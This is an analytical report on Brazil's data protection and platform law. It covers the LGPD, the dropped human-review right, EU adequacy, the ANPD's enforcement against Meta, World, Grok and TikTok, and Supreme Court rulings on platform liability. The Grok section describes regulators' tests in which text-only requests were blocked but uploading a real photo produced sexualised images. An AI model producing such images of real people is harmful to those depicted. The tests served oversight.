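The argument that Brazil's data protection law was a domestic project rests on the dates. Brazil published its first draft in 2010, the European Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012, and the EU adopted it in April 2016. *Draft Privacy Law on the Protection of Personal Data* (2015), an English version of Brazil's late-2015 text, already based data protection on "informational self-determination", a person's control over information about them, and the LGPD kept the phrase. The 1988 Constitution had also given Brazilians the right to see and correct what public databases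 hold on them, called *habeas data*.

But Brazil was borrowing from Europe before the GDPR existed, so the dates do not show that the drafters worked independently. The EU's 1995 data protection directive already included legitimate interests, independent authorities and limits on sending data abroad. The German Constitutional Court had made informational self-determination famous in a 1983 ruling on the census.

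Brazil's contribution was mostly deciding to have such a law, fitting it into local institutions and bargaining over the exceptions. The EU did not write the drafts or make Congress vote, but the law's basic rights and duties are largely European. This supports Bradford's point that borrowing EU rules saves work. It fits less well with the role she gives to lobbying by local companies, because in Brazil the ministry started the project, years before the GDPR applied.

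### How Brazil lost human review

Article 20 is the LGPD's most important provision for AI. It applies when a company makes a decision about someone solely by automated means, for example when software rejects a loan application or sets a credit profile. In the version Congress passed in 2018, the person could ask for a review "by a natural person". Brazil removed that requirement in four steps:

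1. In December 2018 Temer issued Provisional Measure 869, mainly to create the missing data protection authority. It also rewrote Article 20. In Machado Meyer's *Comparative Table*, a law firm's side-by-side version of the texts, the words requiring an individual to do the review are gone from the measure.
2. Congress converted the measure into Law 13,853 of July 2019. It kept Temer's shorter sentence but added a paragraph that again required a person to carry out the review, under rules that the authority could adapt to a company's size.
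3. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that paragraph.
4. Congress upheld the veto later in 2019. Serpro, the federal government's data-processing company, explained the result in Serpro's *Congresso aprecia veto ao artigo 20 da LGPD*: another machine can now do the review.

The law took effect only in September 2020, so no one ever used the original right.

The main argument for the veto was that compulsory human review would affect the volume and price of loans, and through them inflation and monetary policy. Mayer Brown's *Brazilian Data Protection Law Partial Vetoes* (2019) names the Ministry of the Economy, the science and communications ministry, the Comptroller General's office and the Central Bank as the bodies behind it.

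This was a large claim for a modest duty, since a company would have had to provide a reviewer only on request and the paragraph allowed lighter rules for small firms. European lenders had been under a comparable duty since May 2018. The cost would have depended on how many people asked for a review, which nobody could know before the law was in force.

Congress overruled Bolsonaro on other points. Serpro counts nine vetoes connected with the law, of which Congress rejected five. Congress restored the regulator's powers to suspend databases and prohibit processing, but not human review.

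When a bank's software rejects a loan application, the applicant has different rights in the EU and Brazil. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the bank may make such a decision by software alone only if the contract requires it, a law authorises it or the applicant has explicitly agreed. When it relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the applicant have a person step in, give their side and contest the result. In Brazil the bank needs no special permission. The applicant can ask for a review and for the criteria behind the decision, but the bank can have software do the review and can withhold the criteria as a trade secret. If it withholds them, the regulator may audit the system for discrimination.

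The Brazilian article is broader in one respect. It covers any automated decision that affects a person's interests, while the European one covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A shop that uses software to define a customer's consumer profile may fall under the Brazilian article but not the European one.

How much Brazilians lost is debatable, because a human reviewer can approve whatever the software decided, and a second program can catch a wrong income figure. But a program with the same data and assumptions will probably repeat an unfair decision, and it cannot consider a circumstance that no one recorded. Brazilian legal scholars have criticised the change for this reason.

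Whether automated decisions need human review is still unsettled. On 15 May 2025 the ANPD published a technical note on AI and automated decisions after asking the public for contributions (Furtado, *Insights from the ANPD's new Technical Note on automated decisions*). It plans to regulate the subject and could set standards for what counts as a real review. Requiring a human in every case would be legally risky, since Congress considered that requirement and let it drop. The AI bill would restore human review for some systems.

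### A constitutional right and a European finding

In February 2022, Constitutional Amendment 115 added the protection of personal data to the fundamental rights in Article 5 of the Constitution, alongside the older rights to private life and the secrecy of communications. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also treats data protection as a right separate from privacy. An ordinary majority in Congress can still amend the LGPD, but courts can now strike down a law that leaves personal data unprotected.

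The amendment also affected the state's own use of data. The LGPD exempts public security, national defence and criminal investigation, but in September 2022 the Supreme Court relied on the constitutional right to data protection to hold that the law's main principles still apply when public bodies process data, even for intelligence work.

That ruling later helped Brazil when the European Commission assessed its data protection. If the Commission finds that another country protects personal data adequately, companies can send data there freely. Otherwise they usually need special contract clauses or other safeguards. The Commission opened the procedure for Brazil on 5 September 2025, the EDPB gave its opinion in November, and the Commission adopted the decision on 26 January 2026. The ANPD recognised the EU in return through its Resolution 32/2026, and the two sides announced both decisions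 on 27 January, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

Before Brazil, only two Latin American countries had full EU adequacy status, Argentina since 2003 and Uruguay since 2012 (Baladi, Lukic and Hubert, 2026, *What Brazil's Adequacy Status Will Mean For EU Data Flow*). *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards* (Kanstinger, 2026) describes the EU-Brazil arrangement as covering transfers for business, administration and research.

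The legal test is whether the other country's protection is "essentially equivalent" to Europe's. The Commission said in its decision that this does not require "a point-to-point replication of Union rules". It accepted Brazil's credit-protection ground, its low ceiling on fines and its lack of a clear duty to carry out impact assessments, which left real room for independent choices.

Brazil nevertheless moved closer to Europe as the two sides approached a decision. Congress made the ANPD independent of the Presidency in 2022, and a provisional measure in September 2025 turned it into a full regulatory agency, less than two weeks after the Commission opened the formal procedure. European approval was probably one motive, but there were others. The 2019 law had already provided for a change in the ANPD's status, and in September 2025 the ANPD also became responsible for a new law on children's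 online safety.

Guidance from Brazil's data protection regulator, the ANPD, has also moved closer to European rules. Its conditions for relying on legitimate interests are similar to those of the EU's Court of Justice, and its definition of an international transfer matches that of the European Data Protection Board. Much of the copying therefore took place through guidance issued after Congress passed the law.

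Trade was also a factor in the decision, which Duball's *Brazil, EU finalize adequacy agreement* describes as part of a wider trade partnership between the EU and several Latin American countries. Brazil took the idea of an adequacy test from Europe, and the ANPD's rules added an express requirement to weigh diplomatic relations and trade when assessing another country.

When it grants adequacy, the EU seems to look for convergence on the main principles, and even more for an independent regulator, while tolerating local choices elsewhere. But adequacy measures how well a country protects data that comes from Europe, which may not be how well it protects its own citizens. Human review is the best example. The EDPB wrote that Article 20 "in substance mirrors" its European counterpart, and the Commission called the two similar, but neither passage addresses Article 20's lack of a guaranteed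 human reviewer. The Commission added that a company that collects data in the EU will usually make any automated decision itself and so fall directly under the GDPR. Because Europeans will rarely depend on Article 20, the Commission had little reason to insist on a right that mattered mostly to Brazilians.

The decision gives the EU some continuing influence over Brazilian law. The Commission must review it after four years, and can suspend, amend or repeal it if protection declines. It has said it will watch impact assessments, trade secrecy, breach notices and the sanctions regime, among other points. If Congress weakened the LGPD again, it would risk the free flow of data from Europe, which was not at stake in 2019. Other governments may follow the EU's example. In November 2026 the British government announced a dialogue with the ANPD, described in DCMS's *UK-Brazil international data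 transfers arrangements* (2026).

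## Enforcement: the data protection authority and the Meta AI training case

The LGPD took effect in September 2020, before Brazil had a working regulator to apply it. The ANPD existed in law, but its first president took office only that November. Four years later, when it still had no permanent staff of its own, the ANPD ordered Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, to stop training AI on Brazilians' data.

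### From a veto to a regulatory agency

President Temer vetoed the authority in August 2018 and recreated it four months later. Its legal status has changed several times since, as the ANPD's *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026) sets out:

| Date | Legal act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Provisional Measure 869, later Law 13,853 of July 2019 | An authority inside the Presidency |
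| November 2020 | Appointment of the first president | The ANPD starts work |
| June 2022 | Provisional Measure 1,124, later Law 14,460 of October 2022 | A legal entity separate from the Presidency |
| January 2023 | Decree 11,401 | A link to the Ministry of Justice, with the same autonomy |
| September 2025 | Provisional Measure 1,317, later Law 15,352 of February 2026 | A regulatory agency with its own career staff |

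Before 2022 the ANPD already decided cases independently, but it depended on the Presidency for its budget, equipment and contracts. This was awkward for a regulator that supervises how the federal government uses personal data. The 2022 law separated the ANPD from the Presidency, although it still relied on the Presidency, and later on the Ministry of Justice, for administrative support.

Each big change to the ANPD began with a provisional measure. Presidents Temer, Bolsonaro and Lula agreed on little else, but each issued one that strengthened the agency, and Congress converted all three into law.

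Agency status lengthened the directors' terms from four years to five. It also gave the ANPD an audit office and a general counsel to defend its decisions in court, according to IAPP. The agency has more independence in its decisions but also faces more federal oversight (Baumert 2026, *Elevation of Brazil ANPD to federal regulator brings tougher enforcement tests*).

### Staff, money and sanctions

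The ANPD began with 36 appointed posts, about one for every six million Brazilians. All its staff were on loan from other public bodies, and people on loan tend to return to their original employers. Turnover was 27.6% in 2025, within the agency's own limit of 35%.

Two groups of new staff should change this. In 2024 the government let the ANPD hire 213 people on temporary contracts of up to five years, with an expected start in 2026. The law that made it an agency added 200 permanent posts for data protection specialists. MLex's *Brazil's ANPD could triple staff in focus on online child protection* reports that the staff could grow to three times its earlier size.

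If the ANPD fills all 413 posts, it will have about two new employees per million people. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has roughly 300 staff for about 68 million people, which is more than four per million. The gap may widen again when the temporary contracts end, because the 200 permanent posts come to slightly less than one per million. The ANPD now also enforces the children's online safety law.

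The ANPD faced limits besides money. Its budget has grown, but in 2025 it carried out only about 35% of its planned purchases, against a target of 80%. It also published neither of the two regulatory agenda items it had planned to publish that year.

The ANPD can investigate a company for years without punishing it. To impose a penalty it has to open a separate sanction case, and it has concluded few of these:

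| Year | Sanction cases open | Concluded | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9 | 3 | 474 days |
| 2024 | 7 | 6 | 609 days |
| 2025 | Not stated | 0 | None |

The ANPD had seven cases open in 2024 but had started only one of them that year. Its decisions took more than twice its baseline of 288 days.

The early penalties were small. The first fine, in July 2023, was R$14,400, against Telekall, a small telemarketing company. Most of the other early cases concerned public bodies, which the ANPD cannot fine under the LGPD.

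Inspections were more frequent. Under its plan for 2024 and 2025, the ANPD carried out 45 on people's rights over their data, 27 on facial recognition, 8 on children's data and 4 on data scraping, the automated copying of information from websites. Most inspections end in advice or corrections, so they don't appear in the table. Neither does the Meta order, because a preventive order is not a penalty.

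### The order against Meta

Meta's new privacy policy took effect in Brazil on 26 June 2024, according to *AI and Personal Data*, a note by the law firm Azevedo Sette. It allowed the company to train generative AI on material people had posted on its platforms.

On 2 July the ANPD ordered Meta to suspend that part of the policy and to stop using Brazilians' personal data for this purpose in all its products. The order also protected people who had no Meta account but appeared in other people's posts. The fine for disobeying was R$50,000 a day, according to the Brazilian law firm Campos Thomaz (2024).

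A preventive order lets the ANPD act before it has finished an investigation. In the Meta case, the agency cited an imminent risk of serious harm that would be hard to repair. That concern applies to AI training because a photo's influence is hard to remove from a trained model, even if the company deletes the photo from its database.

Miriam Wimmer, the director who wrote the vote, relied on four preliminary findings:

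- **Legal ground.** Meta relied on its "legitimate interest" in training AI. The LGPD does not accept that ground for sensitive data, and ordinary posts and photos often reveal a person's religion, health or ethnic origin.
- **Information.** Meta had not told users about the change in a clear and accessible way.
- **Objection.** People who wanted to refuse faced too many obstacles.
- **Children.** Meta would process children's and teenagers' data without adequate safeguards.

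None of this required an AI law. In *O caso ANPD v. Meta*, the legal scholars Lima and Augustini connect the vote with the LGPD's general principles, such as good faith, purpose and transparency, and argue that developers must respect them from the design of a generative model onward.

Data Privacy Brasil's *Decisão da ANPD contra Meta é acertada* (2024), a statement by a research and advocacy group, praised the order as consistent with the LGPD and the rules of administrative procedure. Hye Jung Han of Human Rights Watch told Fortune (2024) that the order would help protect children whose photos might otherwise be used to train tools that make abusive images.

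Ronaldo Lemos, who had proposed the Marco Civil in 2007, disagreed. He told Fortune that the ANPD had punished Meta for being open about a practice that other large technology companies did not disclose, and he thought others would "very likely" respond by disclosing less. This is a serious objection to any enforcement that starts from a published privacy policy. The ANPD partly answered it by opening an inquiry the same year into how X, formerly Twitter, used its users' data to train its Grok chatbot, but that inquiry had produced no penalty by the end of 2025.

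Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider. On 10 July the ANPD upheld the order but gave the company more time to show that it had complied, according to *Upheld preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation. A week later Meta switched off the generative AI features it already offered in Brazil, saying that it would talk to the ANPD about its concerns. The order barred Meta from training models on Brazilian data but did not require it to withdraw these features.

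Meta may have withdrawn these features out of caution, since messages typed into an AI tool might become training data. The withdrawal was also a way to pressure the regulator, because Brazilian users lost visible features in exchange for a protection they couldn't see.

On 30 August the ANPD lifted the order after approving a compliance plan. According to Digital Policy Alert, Meta agreed to notify Facebook and Instagram users, make its privacy notice more precise, and tell people they could object. The plan excluded data from the accounts of people under 18 while the ANPD completed its investigation. In October Meta launched its AI assistant in Brazil.

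The fine was too small to explain why Meta cooperated. Disobeying for all 59 days would have cost the company R$2.95 million. The delay to its products probably mattered more, as did the risk that Brazilian courts would treat the ANPD's findings as evidence in other lawsuits.

### What Brazilians gained, and what Europeans had

Meta announced the same change in the European Union and Britain on 4 June, according to Rede Onda Digital, a Brazilian regional news site. Privacy groups complained to several national regulators. On 14 June, before the policy took effect, Meta paused its plans at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission, its main EU regulator. Meta did not start training on Europeans' data until May 2025.

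| | Brazil | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped the training | A preventive order, six days after the policy took effect | A regulator's request, before the policy took effect |
| Length of the pause | About two months | About eleven months |
| Notices to users | Part of the compliance plan | Part of Meta's own plan from the start |
| Objection | Easier under the compliance plan | A form from the start |
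| Final result | Training on adults' posts, with a way to object | Training on adults' public posts, with a way to object |

Brazilians and Europeans ended up with similar outcomes. Meta gave Brazilians what it had offered Europeans from the beginning only after Brazil's regulator acted, but it did so within two months. Brazilians also lost the protection of the pause much sooner than Europeans did.

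In one respect, the compliance plan may have given Brazilians more than the statute does. The LGPD's right to object is narrower than the GDPR's, but the plan let Brazilians object without proving that Meta had done anything illegal. The ANPD thus negotiated something close to a European right that Congress had not adopted.

The gain is limited because most people ignore privacy notices, so a system that uses everyone's data unless they object will use most people's data. Facebook notices also do not reach people who have no account but appear in a friend's photos, although the July order had covered them.

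The case also bears on the Brussels effect, because if Meta had found it cheaper to run one privacy system worldwide, Brazilians would have received European notices without an order. Instead, Meta had different arrangements for different regions, and not only for AI. A 2024 decision on the website of TRF3, the federal court region that includes São Paulo, concerns a lawsuit against WhatsApp, Facebook's Brazilian company and the ANPD. The plaintiffs wanted WhatsApp to stop sharing Brazilians' data for the Meta group's own purposes, in line with the company's 2021 privacy policy for the EU. They asked for a daily fine of at least R$200,000, four times the ANPD's figure in the AI case. Their decision to sue the ANPD as well suggests that some Brazilians expected little from it.

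### Paying for iris scans

World, a project that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, scans people's irises to give them digital proof that they are human. It opened in São Paulo in November 2024 and rewarded participants with cryptocurrency. The ANPD began an inspection that month.

In January 2025 the agency ordered Tools for Humanity, the company behind the project, to stop paying people for iris scans. Iris data is sensitive data under the LGPD, so the company relied on consent, which must be freely given. The ANPD reasoned that money could interfere with consent, especially for people in financial need. The company appealed and lost, paused its scans in Brazil, and in March failed again to have the payments restored.

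The ANPD banned payment for iris scans but not the scanning itself, and the business shrank without the payments. Spain's regulator had gone further in March 2024, ordering the company to stop collecting the data altogether. Palhares and Villela, lawyers who reviewed the ANPD's work in 2025, list biometric data among its main cases that year and describe the agency as stricter and more proactive than before.

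### Sexualised images made with Grok

Unlike the Meta case, which concerned training data, the Grok case concerned an AI system's output. In early January 2026 users of X were asking Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, to undress women and children in photos. Erika Hilton, a member of the Chamber, complained to the ANPD on 14 January. So did the consumer organisation Idec, the children's rights group Instituto Alana and a digital policy office in the Presidency.

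The ANPD had already begun its own tests, which it describes in a technical note (ANPD 2026). From 9 to 16 January, inspectors tried the free versions of Grok on two websites. They used photos of a staff member and no images of children.

1. The inspectors asked for nude images of a particular person without supplying a photo. Grok generated images but blurred them, blocked the download and refused to remove the blur.
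2. They then uploaded real photos and asked for changes. Grok replaced the person's clothes and put them in an intimate, sexualised setting.

The safeguards worked against text-only requests but failed when a user uploaded a photo, which was how people were using Grok against real victims.

The note's legal argument could apply far beyond this case. It treats a synthetic image of an identifiable person as that person's data, so making the image is processing personal data and needs a legal ground. If the process uses biometric data, the stricter rules for sensitive data apply. X had no legal ground, and people who post holiday photos do not expect a company to turn those photos into sexual images. X's terms had banned such images since 2019, so users had a reason to expect protection.

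The ANPD rejected in advance the defence that users, not X, had asked for the images, because X had deliberately built Grok into its platform and the images could not exist without it. It also pointed out that app stores listed Grok as suitable from the age of 12.

In the separate inquiry into Grok's training data, X had told the ANPD that its security team considered the overall risks minimal. X described safeguards only for text, because Grok could not yet generate video or audio when the ANPD asked. The exchange shows a weakness in supervising AI through written answers, since a product can change a lot between the question and the inspection.

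On 20 January the ANPD, federal prosecutors and Senacon, the national consumer secretariat, sent X a joint recommendation. According to IAPP, they demanded, among other things, that X set up a procedure within 30 days to find and remove images already on the platform, and immediately suspend the accounts that made them. They also demanded an impact assessment of Grok's synthetic content, which the LGPD requires only when the regulator asks for one.

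X replied that it had deleted thousands of posts, Firstpost reported. On 11 February the three bodies found this insufficient because X had sent no technical evidence that its measures worked, and preliminary tests still produced sexualised images. According to Digital Policy Alert, the ANPD and Senacon then ordered X to stop every version of Grok from producing such images and to prove within five working days that it had done so. The prosecutors demanded monthly reports, and X could face fines.

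At about the same time, Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation, Italy's data protection authority issued a warning, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. The ANPD cited all of these actions, but it had run its own tests and based its argument on Brazilian law. Its order was more specific than Italy's warning but less severe than a block.

### The AI sandbox

A regulatory sandbox lets companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. The ANPD launched one for AI in June 2025, for up to three participants over 20 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority launched regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence*. The University of São Paulo's Center for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning does the testing.

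The three companies are all small by the standards of the AI industry:

- **Prevvine** makes STAIDOC, a medical assistant that uses language models adapted to Brazil.
- **Synapse AI** makes Trajetto, which manages the flow of passengers on railways.
- **Metatext** makes Guardion.AI, which monitors the security of generative AI and autonomous agents.

The plan has six cycles. In a full cycle, the companies fill in forms about their systems, the university tests the systems, and each company receives an opinion that guides the next round. The first cycle began on 18 March 2026 and covered only the forms and preparation. The ANPD published its report on 2 July, and the sandbox is due to run until December 2026, according to TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026).

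That report, the ANPD's *1º Relatório Parcial de Monitoramento*, mainly describes practical problems and contains no test results or conclusions about compliance. Connecting Prevvine's system to the university's evaluation software took three rounds of adjustments. Metatext had to narrow its project to two questions, whether its tool is transparent and whether the bank customers' data it receives stays anonymous. Companies were e-mailing documents to a coordinator's university address when they should have used a shared platform.

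Next, five health professionals from different parts of Brazil will test Prevvine by each writing 30 prompts and judging the answers. These 150 prompts can expose common faults, such as unclear language or answers with no traceable source, but they are too few to measure how often a rare, dangerous medical error occurs.

The sandbox may still be useful to the ANPD. The forms include a question on how each company meets Article 20 of the LGPD, which covers automated decisions. Seeing how companies explain the decisions of three working systems could help the ANPD write its planned rules on that subject. Its inspectors can also examine AI products without first accusing anyone.

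The scheme cannot show how a large company behaves under supervision, because all three participants volunteered and none builds the most capable models. It also cannot show whether supervision made the products safer, because it has no comparison group of similar companies outside the scheme.

### How far a small regulator can push

The Meta case is the best evidence that a small regulator in a large market can change a global company's behavior. In two months, the ANPD got Meta to change its notices and its objection process, using staff on loan and the threat of a tiny fine. World also stopped paying for scans. Neither result required a sanction case, which would have taken well over a year.

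The sceptical view is that the ANPD rarely acts, and settles when it does. It concluded nine sanction cases in 2023 and 2024 and none in 2025, so the AI case led to no penalty against Meta in that period. Meta got permission for what it had wanted to do in June 2024, on terms it already offered in Europe. Some organisations also failed to meet smaller duties. TeleSíntese's *ANPD avalia abrir processos sancionadores contra 21 entidades* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the ANPD was considering sanction cases against 21 public bodies and companies that had ignored orders about naming a data protection officer and giving people a way to contact them. Google and the food delivery company iFood also had matters outstanding.

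Both views are partly right, because they concern different powers. A preventive order is quick and needs few staff, and it works best when a company is waiting to launch something or depends on a practice that the ANPD can stop. Meta wanted to train its models and launch its assistant. X already had its product on the market and had less to lose from delay. Three weeks after the joint recommendation, its safeguards were still failing. Punishing past conduct takes staff and time, which the ANPD has lacked.

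In August 2026 the ANPD also imposed a large penalty, fining ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, R$153.7 million for processing children's and teenagers' data without a valid legal ground (ANPD, 2026). The LGPD caps fines at R$50 million per infraction. The agency found five infractions, so the maximum was R$250 million, and the fine was about 61% of that.

The violations occurred both in accounts that children had opened and in the version of TikTok that requires no account. ByteDance must delete the data it collected unlawfully. It had also offered a compliance plan, which the ANPD's board approved on appeal. The plan gives accounts of under-16s the strictest privacy settings unless a parent agrees to change them, and removes all advertising in Brazil from the version that requires no account.

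The TikTok case weakens the claim that the ANPD only settles, since the agency both imposed a fine and accepted a plan. But the fine came about two years after inspectors set out their findings in a 2024 technical note, and ByteDance could still appeal to the board. The advertising change shows that a platform can alter its product for Brazil alone when the regulator insists. This helps Brazilians, but people in other countries won't benefit unless their own regulators ask for the same.

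The ANPD's duties are growing at least as fast as its staff. Under two decrees of May 2026, it began monitoring AI apps and app stores for intimate images made without consent, according to an ANPD operational plan. Jornal de Brasília's *Brasil cobra plataformas para barrar criação de imagens de violência sexual infantil* (2026) reports that in November the ANPD joined the Ministry of Justice and the Federal Police in checking platforms' safeguards against AI-made images of child sexual abuse.

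Brazilian governments can be as uncooperative as foreign companies. *Paraná pode ser punido pela ANPD em meio à privatização da Celepar* (Queiroz, 2026) reports that the ANPD investigated facial recognition in Paraná's state schools and found five irregularities in the handling of pupils' biometric data. One was that the state education department obstructed the ANPD's inspectors. The ANPD can order the state to stop using the system but cannot fine the state.

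## Platform liability: a bill that failed and a court that ruled

The ANPD's original powers cover personal data, not liability for harmful posts. Until 2025, Article 19 of the Marco Civil made platforms liable for such posts only if they ignored a court order to remove them. Congress spent three years on a bill that would have given platforms wider duties but never passed it, and judges then made the rules instead.

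### Bill 2630

Senator Alessandro Vieira introduced Bill 2630 in May 2020, while false claims about COVID-19 were spreading on social media. The Senate passed it on 30 June by 44 votes to 32. The bill's most disputed clause required messaging services to record who forwarded messages that later spread widely, and to keep those records for three months. Privacy groups pointed out that a service cannot know in advance which messages will spread, so it would have to record all forwarding.

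In the Chamber, the bill went to Orlando Silva, who had been rapporteur of the LGPD. The forwarding clause disappeared, and by 2023 his text resembled the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in October 2022. The DSA mostly leaves hosts' liability unchanged and regulates how platforms work. The largest platforms must assess the risks their services create, reduce them, pay for outside audits and give researchers access to data. Silva's version imposed equivalents of all these duties on services with more than 10 million users in Brazil.

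The bill went further than the DSA in some respects. It would have made platforms liable for illegal posts they were paid to promote and, during a declared crisis, for posts that users had reported to them. Other clauses would have required platforms to pay news publishers and extended legislators' immunity to what they post online.

In April 2023, after the January storming of government buildings in Brasília by rioters and a series of attacks on schools, the Chamber voted 238 to 192 to fast-track the bill. It scheduled the final vote for 2 May.

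On 1 May Google posted a warning under the search box on its Brazilian home page that the bill could make it harder to tell truth from lies. The consumer secretariat, Senacon, ordered the company to label the message as advertising or pay R$1 million an hour, and Google took it down. Justice Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Court, who was running an inquiry into online disinformation, ordered Google, Meta and others to remove advertisements against the bill. A research group at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro reported that Google's search results favoured the bill's opponents, which Google denied.

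Telegram followed on 9 May with a message telling its Brazilian users that the bill would end freedom of expression. Moraes threatened the service with a 72-hour block. Telegram deleted the message and sent a correction he had dictated.

The Federal Police concluded in January 2024 that Google and Telegram had abused their economic power. The prosecutor-general asked for the case to end without charges, and Moraes closed it later that year, so no court tested the police's conclusion. Companies may campaign against a bill, so the better complaint against Google is that it did so on the page where most Brazilians start a search, and at first did not label the message as its own lobbying.

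People probably overstate the campaign's role in the bill's collapse. On 2 May, a week before Telegram's message, Silva asked to postpone the vote because he did not have a majority. An attempt to fast-track the bill in April 2022 had already fallen eight votes short. Evangelical legislators opposed the 2023 text, fearing that platforms would delete Bible passages, although it expressly protected religious speech. In April 2024 the Chamber's president, Arthur Lira, declared the bill dead and promised a working group to write another, but the group produced no law.

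Some of the objections were sound, whoever made them. Marcel Leonardi's 2010 warning that platforms facing liability would delete too much applied to this bill as well. The bill also relied on broad terms, such as a duty to prevent harm, that someone would have to interpret. Silva first proposed a new supervisory body, then dropped it when opponents called it a ministry of truth. That left no clear regulator to interpret the duties, which was arguably worse for free expression than having an independent regulator.

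### The suspension of X

Moraes had been ordering platforms to block accounts that he said spread attacks on Brazil's democracy. In April 2024 Elon Musk, who owns X, said the company would stop obeying the orders. Many of them were sealed, so outsiders could not judge whether the accounts deserved to be blocked.

In August X closed its Brazilian office, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative. The case then moved quickly:

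| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 August | Moraes gives X 24 hours to name a new representative |
| 30 August | He orders a nationwide block until X names one, obeys earlier orders and pays its fines |
| 2 September | A panel of five justices, including Moraes, upholds the block unanimously |
| 13 September | He takes R$18.35 million from the accounts of X and Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company |
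| 18 September | X becomes reachable again after a change of servers, and Moraes fines it R$5 million a day |
| 20 September | X names a representative |
| 8 October | Moraes lifts the block after X pays the last of its fines |

X blocked the accounts and paid about R$28.6 million in total, including the money taken from Starlink. The case showed, at least, that Brazil could make a foreign company obey, which took 39 days.

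Unlike WhatsApp when it was blocked in 2015 and 2016, X could do what the judge asked, and the order came from the highest court. Losing one of its larger markets, with roughly 20 million users, probably hurt X more than the fines did.

The block did considerable harm to bystanders. Everyone in Brazil lost the service, and Moraes threatened a fine of R$50,000 a day against anyone who reached it through a VPN, software that hides a user's location. Justice Luiz Fux voted for the block but objected to penalties on people who had no part in the case. Taking money from Starlink was also hard to defend, because it is a separate company with other shareholders and had not disobeyed the orders about accounts.

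### The Supreme Court rewrites Article 19

The two cases that ended the old liability rule were much smaller disputes. In one, someone set up a fake Facebook profile in the name of a person with no account and used it to insult others. In the other, users of Orkut, an early social network owned by Google, created a group to mock a teacher. Both platforms refused or ignored a removal request but took the content down when a judge ordered it, so neither owed compensation under Article 19. WILMap's *Supreme Court themes 533 and 987*, an entry in a Stanford database of internet liability law, dates the appeals to 2017.

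On 26 June 2025 the Supreme Court (STF) held, by eight votes to three, that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional. The majority reasoned that a general requirement of a court order gives fundamental rights and democracy too little protection, according to the court's own summary, *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros*. The judges called the defect "progressive", meaning that the law had become inadequate as circumstances changed. They left the text in place and said how courts must read it until Congress passes a better law.

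Justices André Mendonça, Edson Fachin and Nunes Marques dissented. Itabira Online reported during the trial that Mendonça thought platforms were not responsible for how their users exercise free expression. Machado Meyer's *Brazilian Supreme Court changes platform liability regime* records that by 12 June seven justices had voted against the article and only Mendonça for it, although the seven disagreed about how much of it to strike down.

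Thirteen requests for clarification followed, and the court answered them on 17 June 2026. These are the rules after that second judgment:

| Content or service | When the platform is liable |
|---|---|
| Defamation and other wrongs against a person's honour | If it ignores a court order, as before |
| Most other crimes and unlawful acts, and accounts reported as fake | If it leaves the content up after a complaint, unless a careful review shows reasonable doubt that it is unlawful |
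| Paid advertisements, boosted posts and artificial amplification | Even without a complaint, unless it proves that it acted diligently and in reasonable time |
| Seven groups of serious crime | If it fails systematically to prevent or remove such content; single posts fall under the complaint rule |
| E-mail, private messages, closed video meetings and services that do not interfere with the flow of information | If it ignores a court order |
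| Online marketplaces | Under consumer law |

The seven groups are anti-democratic acts, terrorism, incitement to suicide or self-harm, incitement to discrimination, crimes against women, sexual and other serious crimes against children and vulnerable people, and human trafficking. Liability depends on fault in every row except the last.

The categories would apply differently to the two original cases. Someone in the first victim's position today could report the fake profile, and Facebook would be liable if it did nothing. The teacher would still need a court order, because the ruling treats mockery as a matter of honour. Mendonça, who lost on the general question, wrote the prevailing vote on the outcome of the teacher's case.

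The court also told platforms to set up complaint systems, explain their decisions, allow appeals and publish yearly transparency reports. Each must keep a representative in Brazil with full powers to answer to courts, supply information and pay fines. Moraes had blocked X to enforce that duty, which now applies to every service operating in the country.

The duty of care, the transparency reports and the stricter treatment of paid content were all in Silva's text of Bill 2630. The general rule is close to the notice-and-takedown clause that the Ministry of Justice tried and dropped in 2010. So Brazil gave up its most distinctive internet rule and moved toward Europe's without a vote in Congress.

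### What the second judgment settled

*Brazilian Supreme Court refines its decision on application providers’ liability in ruling* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Trench Rossi Watanabe, lists the changes. The most useful for free expression is the exception for reasonable doubt, which gives a platform some reason to keep a contested post. To rely on it, a company will need records of how it assessed the complaint, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. Another change encourages removal, because a platform that wrongly leaves a post up now shares liability with the post's author for the full damage.

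*Proposta consolidada Ministro Dias Toffoli*, by one of the two justices in charge of the cases, lists who lost on each point. Flávio Dino opposed the exception for reasonable doubt. Mendonça, Nunes Marques and Fux wanted the duty of care to apply only to content that strictly matched the definition of a crime or was manifestly unlawful. They lost, so a platform must act at once against content such as incitement to discrimination, with no test for borderline cases.

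The court did not say what a valid complaint must contain or how quickly a platform must respond. It was also unclear at first which companies the ruling covered, because the 2025 text switched between "application providers", which includes almost any online service, and "social network providers". NIC.br, which carries out the decisions of the Internet Steering Committee, asked for clarification. The new exception for services that do not interfere with the flow of information partly answers this, but it is not yet clear which services qualify.

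### Decrees to fill the gaps

President Lula signed two decrees on 20 May 2026, four weeks before the second judgment. In that judgment the court added a sentence recognising that the government may regulate the subject. Decree 12,975 took effect on 20 July, according to Digital Policy Alert.

Santos and Brant (2026), who both work on digital policy in the Presidency, make the government's case in *Brazil Moves to Increase Citizens' Security Online*. They describe rules that require platforms to check advertisers, keep data about advertisements so that victims of fraud can seek redress, and tell people who complain about a post what the platform did and why. A second decree, on violence against women, gives platforms two hours to remove intimate images posted without consent. The ANPD supervises platforms by judging whether their systems work, but it may not order the removal of a particular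 post.

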